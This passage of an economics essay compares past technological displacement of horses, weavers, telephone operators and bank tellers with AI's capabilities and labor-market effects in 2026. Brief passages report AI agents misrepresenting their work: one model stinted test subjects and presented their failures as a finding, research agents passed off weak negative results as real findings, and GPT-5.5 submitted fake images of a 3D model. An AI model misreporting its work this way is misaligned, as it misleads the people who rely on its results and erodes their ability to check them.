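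The study also compares occupations only with one another. If a machine halved employment in every occupation, there would be no difference between them to measure. The patents can therefore help identify which workers are likely to lose relative to others, but they cannot show whether nearly all workers could lose at once, as horses did.

### Six cases side by side

A single case can show what happened to a whole group. Horses lost nearly all their work, and hand spinners and hand-loom weavers lost most of their work or income. Telephone operators' jobs disappeared, but the next generation of young women found other jobs. The number of bank tellers is falling, but their pay is holding up. New technology caused no lasting unemployment among American workers in the 1960s.

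| Case | Share of the work machines covered | Did higher demand create work for the group? | Other work available | Pay relative to upkeep | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working horses, US | Long routes at first, nearly everything by the 1940s | Yes with railroads, no with trucks and tractors | Almost none | Fell below it | 15 years in towns, about 40 on farms |
| Hand spinners, Britain | Nearly all spinning | No, machines made the extra yarn | Little, and often far away | Too low for many to live on | About 60 years |
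| Hand-loom weavers, Britain | About a tenth in 1820, most by the 1840s | Yes at first, then mostly in mills | Little, especially for older men | A week's pay bought 63 percent less food by 1818–25 | Pay more than halved in 14 years |
| Telephone operators, US | Local calls, the core of the job | Hardly | Plenty, except where the Depression was worst | About 5 percent less for those still working | At once in each city, decades nationally |
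| Bank tellers, US | One main task, then many more | Yes until about 2007, then no | Probably plenty, but hard to trace | Well above it | Slow for decades, then down by a third in ten years |
| US workers in the 1960s | A small share | Yes, once spending recovered | Plenty for most, little in coal regions | Well above it for most | Output per hour rose about 2.5 percent a year |

Growing demand for the product didn't predict whether workers fared well. People bought far more yarn, cloth and transport as prices fell, but machines did most of the additional work. Demand did almost nothing to help telephone operators, yet young women in their cities still found jobs. Higher demand protects workers only while they still do an essential part of the work.

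The share of an occupation's work that machines covered predicts what happens to the occupation better than what happens to its workers, which depends more on what other work is available. The tractor displaced horses and farmworkers at the same time. White writes in an economic history of the tractor that it freed millions of workers for the growing manufacturing and service sectors. Many of them had a hard time, but unlike the horses, they had growing sectors to move to.

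Pay relative to living costs is harder to use as a predictor, because a fall in pay is usually part of the harm being predicted. Weavers had earned comfortably more than their living costs, but this did not protect them and may even have hastened the arrival of the power loom.

The speed of a decline matters mainly relative to how fast the group would shrink if nobody new joined it. *The Horse Situation*, an April 1926 bulletin in Minnesota Farm Management Service Notes, assumes that a horse lived about fifteen years, so roughly 7 percent died each year. The number of horses on American farms fell by an average of about 5 percent a year between 1918 and 1960, and farmers could manage most of that by raising fewer colts. Telephone companies could also rely on high turnover to reduce the number of operators. In a trade where people stay for forty years, only about 2.5 percent leave each year,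 and any faster decline pushes out people who had planned to stay.

### What observers of horses could see in 1900 and 1925

Filling in such a table is easy with hindsight. A fairer test is whether someone at the time could have done it.

In 1900 most of the numbers looked good for horses. The horse population of American cities had been growing faster than the human population, according to the transportation magazine Access (2016). The number of teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, had tripled between 1870 and 1890, according to a Microsoft company blog. In an article from about that time, reprinted by Ghosts of DC (2018), a Washington horse dealer boasted that good carriage horses were fetching their best prices in fifty years. The dealer was sure cars would never affect the market much, but admitted that wars in Cuba, the Philippines and South Africa had raised demand. The high prices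 were therefore weak evidence about whether cars could do horses' work.

Prices would have been just as misleading a few years earlier. The Minnesota bulletin reports that the price of horses relative to other goods fell from 1887 to 1897, when cars were still a novelty. It then rose until 1911, reaching its highest level in sixty years just before motor vehicles began to displace horses on a large scale.

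Newspapers had been debating the horse's future for a decade. Gizmodo's *What of the Horse a Hundred Years Hence?* reprints an 1890 item on whether horses would become as rare as camels or elephants. An 1891 article in After the American Century's *Historical Document, 1891* (2012) argued that they would stay in fashion. Both discussions were based on electric motors and trolleys, with little information about gasoline engines.

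The tasks cars could already do gave a better warning of which work horses would lose. *The Marvelous Vogue of the Automobile*, a newspaper article from August 1899, described cars carrying passengers and packages over country roads as well as city streets. It predicted that motor vehicles would take over heavy hauling even on farms, though horses might still pull the plow. It also acknowledged that people had predicted the end of the horse many times before. A reader in 1900 could therefore have expected horses to lose their work on the roads but keep much of their work in the fields, which was roughly right for the next 25 years. However, the article gave no date for the change and did not predict the tractor.

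Signs of the horse's decline were public by 1925. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper item from about that year, reported that the country had 17.5 million horses, down from 21.5 million in 1918, and that 43 percent of those on farms were at least ten years old. Compared with other goods, horses were worth less than at any time in sixty years. *The Horse and Mule Outlook* (Frame, 1927), a circular for Missouri farmers, reported that farmers raised only 34 colts for every thousand horses and mules in 1926. By the Minnesota bulletin's estimate, they needed 67 to keep the numbers steady.

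The cost of keeping horses was also known. The bulletin calculated that the four horses on a typical Minnesota farm ate the crops from eighteen acres, or 14 percent of the farm's improved land, and took up nearly 10 percent of the farmer's time. It added that few farmers realized how much their horses cost, because they paid so little of it in cash.

The experts still misjudged what would follow. The Minnesota bulletin suggested that it was probably time to breed more good young mares, so that the decline would not go too far. Frame had no doubt that tractors would soon be able to cultivate corn, and he knew that their inability to do so was the main obstacle to their use in the Corn Belt. But he expected the displacement of horses to level off and the old cycle of high and low horse prices, which took about 22 years, to resume. His price records began in 1867, so they covered fewer than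 three cycles, nearly all from before the general-purpose tractor, and he could not use them to predict where the decline would stop.

Frame was right that the "horseless farm" was not close. Tractors did not outnumber horses and mules on American farms until 1954 (Southeast AgNet, 2026). But he wrongly assumed that enough small jobs would be left for horses, even though he saw that the machine would soon be able to do their most important remaining job. Small Farmer's Journal's *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South* suggests that most people after the First World War could not imagine a modern economy without an important place for working horses. In the early 1930s, the horse enthusiast Wayne Dinsmore still expected horses to regain first place in the esteem of good farmers (*Four-Footed Servitors Still Valued on Farm*).

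### Weavers in 1805 and 1820, and Americans in 1964

In 1805, an observer would have seen little sign that the power loom threatened hand-loom weavers, since mills had hardly begun to use it and weavers' pay was still high. But machines had already displaced many hand spinners, and newcomers were crowding into weaving. That crowding probably did more than the power loom to cause the first collapse in pay. The table has no column for crowding, so an observer who scored only its five features would have missed the weavers' most immediate problem.

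By 1820 the observer could have filled in most of the weavers' row correctly. Power looms could already compete with good hand weavers, and the mills had few jobs for men. The number of hand weavers was still growing, so an observer who looked only at employment would have missed the danger. But the weavers had already lost more than half of their pay, so even a correct forecast would have come too late to prevent that loss.

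The Ad Hoc Committee had enough information in 1964 to be less alarmed. It could have known that its productivity figures came from a recovery and that a tax cut was about to raise demand. Instead, it compared what it expected machines to do soon with demand in a weak economy. But nobody could be sure in 1964 how quickly spending would recover, and the national commission that corrected the committee in 1966 had already seen the recovery.

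In these tests, the tasks that a machine could already do were the easiest feature to see in time. Observers could also count the jobs open to displaced workers, but not the jobs that would appear later. Demand was harder to judge, as official forecasters found with bank tellers, and timing was even harder to predict. In the discussion of the patent study, the economist John Haltiwanger gave the example of the barcode, which was patented in 1952 but took decades to transform shops.

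### How little six cases can prove

If each of the five features could only be good or bad for workers, they could combine in 32 ways. Six cases can cover at most six of those, so many different rules would fit the table equally well. The cases are also not independent, since spinners and weavers worked in the same industry and country. They differ in kind too: four are occupations, one is a national workforce and one is a population of animals.

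The six famous cases probably make the past look more predictable than it was. Writers remember horses and weavers because they did so badly, and bank tellers because they did surprisingly well for a time. The people who identified the predictive features already knew these outcomes. Few would have thought to compare pay with upkeep if horses had kept their jobs. Liu and colleagues largely avoid this problem by including nearly every census occupation, and they find that exposure explains very little of what happened to any one occupation.

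Horses are the only case here in which a whole class of labor lost nearly all its uses. All five features became unfavorable to them within a few decades, so their history can't show which ones were necessary, or whether a single favorable one would have saved many of them. The other five cases can't show this either, because none involved a machine that could do most of the work in most occupations.

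## How general a substitute for workers AI is in 2026

Power looms could weave and dial exchanges could connect calls, but neither could do the other jobs displaced workers might take. AI could be different because developers train a single system for many kinds of work. How closely AI resembles the engine that displaced horses depends mainly on which jobs it still can't do and how long that will last.

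### What AI can already do

AI agents, which carry out many steps on a computer by themselves, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved famous problems in mathematics. According to Live Science, OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, after about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, followed in November.

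Skill at mathematics might not carry over to unfamiliar work. ARC-AGI-3 more directly tests how well AI handles unfamiliar tasks, using small games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize.

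Tractors also came to do more kinds of work, but more slowly. The Farmall, which could also cultivate corn, came about eight years after the Fordson. But engineers knew exactly what the Fordson lacked, while nobody can list the defects of today's AI so precisely, which makes it harder to predict when developers will fix them. On the other hand, a new AI model is usually better than the last at many tasks at once, whereas a tractor needed a separate implement for each job.

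METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, rates tasks by how long they take people. In its original results, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months, an eightfold rise in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated this work with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgment.

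Everyday work may also be harder for AI than test tasks of the same length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimated lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. At those ratios, a model that seemed able to do a 40-hour task would manage one of about an hour. The exact ratios deserve little weight because Naam inferred the estimates from general benchmark scores.

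### Paid work from start to finish

*Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on less than 3 percent of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. US export controls cut its test short with 22 projects left, and it would have scored 14.6 percent if it had failed all of them.

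The projects were worth about $600 each on average, and the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each one. That looks like a quarter of the price, but the agent failed five times out of six. A client who tries the AI first and hires a freelancer whenever it fails can expect to pay

AI cost + checking cost + (1 − p) × freelancer's price

where p is the AI's chance of success. Trying the AI first saves money only if

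AI cost + checking cost < p × freelancer's price

At a success rate of 16.1 percent and a price of $600, it is worth spending up to about $97 on an AI attempt, including the cost of checking it. A client who spent the full $150 would lose money on average, even if checking were free. At a success rate of 50 percent, it would be worth spending up to $300. This is only a rough guide, because the agent may not have used its whole budget and the projects it can do may be the cheaper ones. Still, AI could cost much less per attempt than a person and not be the cheaper choice.

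Salaried work gives a similar picture. For Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the research group Epoch AI graded models on its own staff's tasks. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, then reported their failures as a key finding. None of six models met Epoch's standard for employees in a November follow-up, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

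An employer has to correct or redo work that meets only 65 percent of the criteria, so AI can improve a lot before it replaces anyone at a task. Epoch has already partly automated one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

### Tasks whose results are hard to check

Models have improved fastest in coding and mathematics partly because a program can check their answers during training and reward the correct ones. Training this way is much harder when nobody can tell quickly whether an answer is good, as when choosing a research topic. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

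Some of their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of credit for each. The agents did all the engineering without help. But they tested their ideas on small datasets, presented weak negative results as real findings and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They used less than half of the credit for each paper. The original papers' authors, asked to grade the results, gave them 2 and 1 out of 6.

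Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since surpassed, but a second run on one of the questions with an OpenAI model had nearly all the same problems. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

The gap is real, but whether it is growing depends on the measure. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose by about 70 percentage points in eight months, while the best score on the freelance projects rose by about 14 points in a similar period. That 14-point rise was still a more than sixfold increase, which is fast progress on messy work.

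Tasks can also move from one kind to the other. Mathematicians once had to check every proof by hand, but a computer can now check one written in a suitable formal language. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI to make more kinds of work measurable and therefore easier to automate. If they are right, work that is hard to check today will protect fewer people from automation later.

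### Who checks the work and who is responsible for it

A person doesn't have to check every step that an AI takes. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who lets AI find the data, analyze them and draft a report, and then checks only the report. The paper calls such a series of steps a chain.

Suppose a job has five steps that each take a person an hour. Checking takes half an hour, whether it covers one step or all five. The AI's attempts take no human time, its errors are independent, and it starts again whenever a check fails. If it gets each step right with probability q, it gets all five right with probability q⁵. The table shows how many minutes of human work the job takes with the AI, compared with 300 minutes by hand.

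| Chance that AI gets a step right | Checking after every step | Checking only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 250 | 386 |
| 75 percent | 200 | 126 |
| 90 percent | 167 | 51 |

As the AI improves from 60 to 90 percent, the other of these two methods becomes the better one, and human work falls by about four-fifths. But if only a person can do the middle step, the job still takes 134 minutes at 90 percent, because that step splits the chain in two. If only a person can do the last step, the job takes 106 minutes.

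Demirer and colleagues find support for the theory in data on both business processes and occupations. AI tends to do neighboring steps, and among workflows in which it could do an equal share of the steps, employers use it less when those steps are scattered. A language model supplied the order of steps for the occupations, but practitioners documented it for the business processes. The number of tasks AI can do is therefore a poor guide to how many jobs it will displace, as the corn farmer's remaining horse work also showed.

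Catalini and colleagues think that the time people have to check AI's work will become the main limit on what the economy gains from AI. Someone also has to accept responsibility when the work is wrong. AI cannot yet reliably replace human checkers. On the freelance test, AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the model itself.

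But a need for human checking doesn't protect many jobs if one person can approve the work of a hundred machines. Employers may also skip the checks to save money, a danger Catalini and colleagues stress. They add that automating junior work removes the training that makes people expert checkers. That could raise the pay of today's experts while leaving beginners without a way into the profession.

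### Coordination and physical work

Companies also need workers who can cooperate. In an example from Imas and colleagues, dividing up the work makes each person more productive, but keeping track of colleagues takes time. The size of firm that produces the most per worker is

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c measures how well its members coordinate. The best size is 6 workers at c = 0.75 and 174 at c = 0.99. Once c exceeds 1, a bigger firm always produces more per worker, so an AI company could grow until it supplied a whole market.

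AI agents seem to be well short of coordinating like a large company. In 2025 studies cited by Imas and colleagues, teams of agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of their tasks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that teams of agents did worse than their best member. Those tests used older models, but in September 2026 an OpenAI researcher still attributed less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes may therefore have resembled many separate attempts more than a large company.

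Workers could lose their jobs suddenly if AI gets better at coordination. In one version of the model, all twelve human specialists keep their jobs until AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85. AI-only firms then become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve lose their jobs at once. The numbers are illustrative, but steady employment may be weak evidence that jobs are safe. Falling pay might give an earlier warning. In another version, AI that only matches the average person leaves everyone employed but cuts the specialists' pay by 30 percent.

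All the tests above involve work on a computer, and an AI that can prove theorems can't lift a patient or repair a roof without a capable robot. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people in 37 percent of American jobs could work entirely from home. An AI without a body would therefore leave most jobs with at least some work that only people could do. Physical work could keep people employed until someone builds a machine for it, much as cultivating corn remained a large job that the Fordson couldn't do. But if displaced office workers crowded into physical jobs, pay there could fall, as it did for the hand-loom weavers.

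### How fast AI is improving and how fast employers can use it

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how fast a leading AI company is progressing. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to help from AI.

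The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Most of the public evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI was already strongest.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of improving AI, less than a year away. Full recursive self-improvement requires agents to do open-ended research, and the two rejected papers suggest that they could not yet do this in summer 2026.

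Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects. For example, AI might find new drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by two of them, had already compared AI with electricity and the internet. Narayanan, one of the two, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

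The need for firms to reorganize around AI is a good reason to expect a delay between what AI can do and what employers use it for. That delay protects workers less if new companies can replace old ones. Cottage weaving did not have to reorganize for the power loom to displace it, because mills took its customers. An AI-only accounting firm could likewise take clients from existing firms without those firms changing, though it would still need clients' trust and legal permission to operate.

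A delay in adopting AI also has to be long to protect people who are already working. If careers last forty years, employers could take twenty years to adopt it and still push many people out of their jobs before they planned to retire.

### Whether AI will do the new tasks too

Earlier machines created work that only people could do. AI may be the first machine that can learn to do much of the new work it creates, and we can't learn much about that possibility from the earlier cases.

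People are still getting some of this work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets, took more hours and combined skills in new ways. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, and larger budgets do not show how much of the work people will keep. METR's test is more direct evidence, because designing evaluations for AI is a fairly new task and people still do it much better than AI does.

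However, AI has begun to take other new tasks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. In the freelance test, a second agent reviewed the first one's work as a demanding client might and sent it back for corrections. The testers thought this improved the results, even though AI judges graded too generously to replace human ones.

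The value of a new task to workers depends on how long people stay ahead of AI at it. Suppose AI needs six years to learn a new occupation and a person needs two. Someone who starts training when the occupation appears then has four years of work before AI catches up. If AI learns twice as fast, it catches up after three years, and the person has only one year of work. People would also be less willing to train for the occupation.

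The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests that AI is getting much better at learning unfamiliar tasks, though the benchmark's games are small and a computer can score them. New occupations often have unclear goals and few examples to learn from, and AI is still weakest in those conditions.

### How AI compares with horses and earlier tools

| Feature | Like the engines that displaced horses | Like earlier tools for people | Unknown |
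|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the work | One system can do many kinds of work, and its range is growing | It leaves people the physical work and much of the judgment | How soon robots and open-ended skills will catch up |
| Demand | AI can supply much of the extra output itself | People still check and correct much of it | How many jobs checking will support |
| Other work | AI may also do the jobs that displaced workers would move to | Physical and personal services still need people | How far pay there would fall if many people moved in |
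| Cost against upkeep | Nothing ties AI's price to a person's cost of living | Failures and checking make it more expensive than it looks | What an acceptable piece of work will cost in a few years |
| Speed | Progress is fast, and buyers need not wait for a factory to build each copy | Laws and organizations change slowly | Whether new AI-only firms will avoid those delays |
| New tasks | No clear precedent, but AI already does some | People still do many of them better | Whether AI or people will learn future tasks faster |

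AI in 2026 looks more like an early tractor on a corn farm than like the machines that had replaced most horses by 1960. It can do a large and growing share of the work, but employers still need people for the rest. The main difference is that a farmer in 1922 knew the one big job the tractor couldn't do, which was cultivating corn. Employers today can't be sure which tasks still require people, or whether AI will learn those tasks one by one or nearly all at once.

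## What jobs data and forecasts about AI show so far

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, low by historical standards. But job growth has stalled, and payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month (Sellers, 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*).

Neither figure is good evidence about AI. A change of 6,000 is much smaller than the survey's margin of error. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that unemployment edged down because people left the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. The rate could stay low even if AI had discouraged some people from looking for work. Hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year, less than the 3.7 percent rise in prices. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly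 shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

The investment bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, points out that the count excludes layoffs that companies didn't announce or didn't blame on AI.

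The count may be too high because AI is a convenient excuse for layoffs. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who argued that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do any of the jobs that companies were cutting. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI, even though it can't yet do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoff announcements, said that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, the money for those jobs was going to AI.

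But the count also misses hiring freezes, jobs that employers never advertise, and workers who leave and aren't replaced. A company that loses customers to a rival using AI would probably blame any layoffs on market conditions. In June, Goldman's model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries, more than twice the monthly average of announced layoffs.

Challenger's firm counted 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 five months later, in October. This 97 percent fall probably has more to do with a few large announcements and with what companies choose to say about their cuts than with any change in AI's ability to replace people.

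*AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Across the whole workforce, that would be more than 4 million people, about twenty times Goldman's count. But the 3 percent is only about 40 respondents, and people often don't know why they lost a job. About 6 percent of those surveyed said they had found a job that did not exist before AI.

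Goldman also estimates that construction employment connected to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend. That is more than the announced layoffs, but the work ends when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers can become electricians quickly.

### The gap among young workers

If employers respond to AI by hiring less, people looking for their first job should be affected first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tested this with records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations whose tasks AI could speed up a great deal, such as software development, with workers of the same age in less exposed ones. After allowing for changes at each firm, they found that employment of these young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to the less exposed ones.

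In their August 2026 revision, which uses data up to June, the gap is 19 percent. They find no comparable gap among experienced workers and no evidence of displacement across the whole economy.

The 19 percent gap is measured relative to employment in less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of these young workers lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown by 10 percent, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by 11 percent. If the less exposed jobs had grown by 23 percent, employment in the exposed ones would have been roughly unchanged.

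Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, and it is largest in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Where they use it mainly to help workers, employment is flat or rising. Base pay has hardly responded. This is the opposite of what happened to the hand-loom weavers, whose numbers kept growing while their pay collapsed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of it appeared before generative AI, and it is smaller in national surveys.

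### Whether interest rates explain it

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) blame the fall in young workers' employment on the Federal Reserve, which began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but they make a good argument from timing against blaming AI. Job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, when few companies could have reorganized around a chatbot.

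They also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The 22-year-olds turn 23 and nobody replaces them, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them. This could explain the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs only if hiring slowed more in the exposed ones, and the job postings suggest it did.

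In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that jobs exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. When they split occupations by sensitivity to interest rates, young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI did worse than average in both halves. Their data on interest rates are coarse and don't distinguish workers by age, so this result doesn't rule out interest rates as the explanation.

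They concede that other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier decline, because with the strictest controls the gap becomes noticeable only in 2024. But the 2022 rise in interest rates is a less convincing explanation for a gap that was still widening in 2026.

Another difficulty is that similar gaps have opened before, as Meng and Chen (2026) point out in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They used government employment records from 21 states to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44. The table shows how employment changed between 2021–22 and the end of 2025. The figure for older workers in other industries follows from their other results.

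| Age | Most exposed industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 24 | −13 percent | +9 percent |
| 35 to 44 | +2 percent | +7 percent |

Employment in the exposed industries fell by 20 percent among young workers and 5 percent among older workers, relative to other industries. Young workers' employment therefore fell by about 16 percent relative to that of older workers. The same calculation gives 15 percent for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18 percent for the 2008–09 recession, both long before generative AI could have been a cause.

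A gap this large is normal after a recession but unusual otherwise, and the United States had no recession between 2022 and 2025. In the two earlier periods, exposed industries also lost older workers, which did not clearly happen this time. An ordinary slump therefore explains the gap less fully, but this doesn't show that AI explains the rest. The size of the gap is also uncertain. Using the government's monthly household survey, Meng and Chen find a relative fall of 12 percent by one method and 2 percent by another.

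### Studies that find little effect

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Bharat Chandar, one of the three researchers behind the payroll study, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the household survey. Fairlie and Wu used the same survey to study the unemployment rate of recent college graduates in the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for work. They compared it with the rates in the four previous summers and with the rates for older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no significant increase, even when they included people who wanted a job but were not searching for one.

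This is compatible with the payroll study. Fairlie and Wu measure whether graduates are out of work, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure how many young people work in particular occupations. Graduates who can't become programmers may take other jobs, and an unemployment rate would not show whether those jobs pay less or make less use of a degree.

Studies that observe which employers use AI disagree about its effects on workers. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that American firms that adopted AI have slowed their junior hiring relative to firms that did not. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that the effects on pay and hours were very close to zero. They also saw a decline among young workers, but it was no larger at workplaces that had adopted AI. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more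 in exposed occupations than in others. Fewer people are also leaving permanent jobs, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily is about the same as elsewhere.

Young Americans are also struggling in ways that AI does not easily explain. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* shows that their employment rate has lagged behind older workers' at every level of education, including among people who rarely compete for office jobs. The St. Louis Fed has published two different explanations. *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) attributes the problem to a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market, in which employers lay off few people but create few openings. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the rise in youth unemployment in the bank's district to what it calls "AI job demand".

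Openings for young people in jobs exposed to AI have probably become scarcer, and AI has probably contributed since 2024, but nobody has convincingly measured how much. Even if AI were the main cause, it would be unclear what would follow, because a drop in new entrants has preceded different outcomes in the past. American farmers raised fewer colts before horses nearly disappeared from farms, but when telephone companies hired fewer beginners, most young women found other work.

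### How Goldman builds its forecast

In January 2026 Goldman estimated that AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of jobs and raise unemployment by about 0.6 percentage points at its peak, or about 1 million people. Edwards reports that Goldman's economists started from government data on jobs and estimated that AI could automate 25 percent of all work hours. They expected AI to raise output per worker by 15 percent. They then applied the past ratio of job losses to productivity gains from technology, a little over 0.4 percent of jobs for each 1 percent of productivity.

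Displacement of 6 or 7 percent can produce a much smaller rise in unemployment because people lose their jobs at different times and most find new ones. A simplified version of the calculation is

extra unemployment = share of workers displaced per year × average years out of work

If AI displaces 6.5 percent of workers evenly over ten years, and each spends a year out of work, unemployment rises by 0.65 points.

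Both of these inputs come from experience with machines that left most other jobs to people. If AI is a general substitute for workers, it can also do many of the jobs that displaced workers apply for, so they will be out of work for longer. If each is out of work for five years, the same displacement raises unemployment by 3.25 points. If employers also cut jobs in proportion to all the hours AI could automate, AI would displace 25 percent of workers instead of 6.5 percent, and unemployment would rise by 12.5 points. All three cases use the same Goldman estimate of what AI can do.

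Catalini and colleagues explain why the past relationship might no longer hold. Earlier automation was mostly limited to routine tasks that someone could write down as explicit rules, while AI can learn any task whose results can be measured. They expect pay for such tasks to fall toward the cost of the computing power needed to do them, however much training people used to need. Goldman's economists are reassured that more than 6 million Americans work in computer-related occupations that did not exist 30 or 40 years ago, but these occupations are now among the most exposed to AI.

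*Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find another job, and that workers aged 35 and over are worst affected. In the simplified calculation, an extra five weeks adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate, so job searches would have to become much longer before the rate looked alarming.

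Goldman has since raised its estimate. In October 2026 it said AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers, and slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3 percent (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The bank still assumed a 15 percent productivity gain, so the forecast depends heavily on how its economists read the historical record. Their original range was already wide, at 3 to 14 percent.

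The October study also found that companies mostly automate during recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady in good years and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage-point rise in national unemployment. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Goldman considers AI layoffs merely delayed and expects another year of low hiring and low firing.

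If Goldman is right that AI's effect on jobs will be delayed until a recession, low unemployment in 2026 is only weak reassurance. But unemployment rises in every recession, so the forecast would seem to come true even if AI weren't the cause. The people who raised alarms in the 1930s and early 1960s mistook slumps for the effects of machines, and people could easily make the same mistake in the next slump.

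### Two records that point in opposite directions

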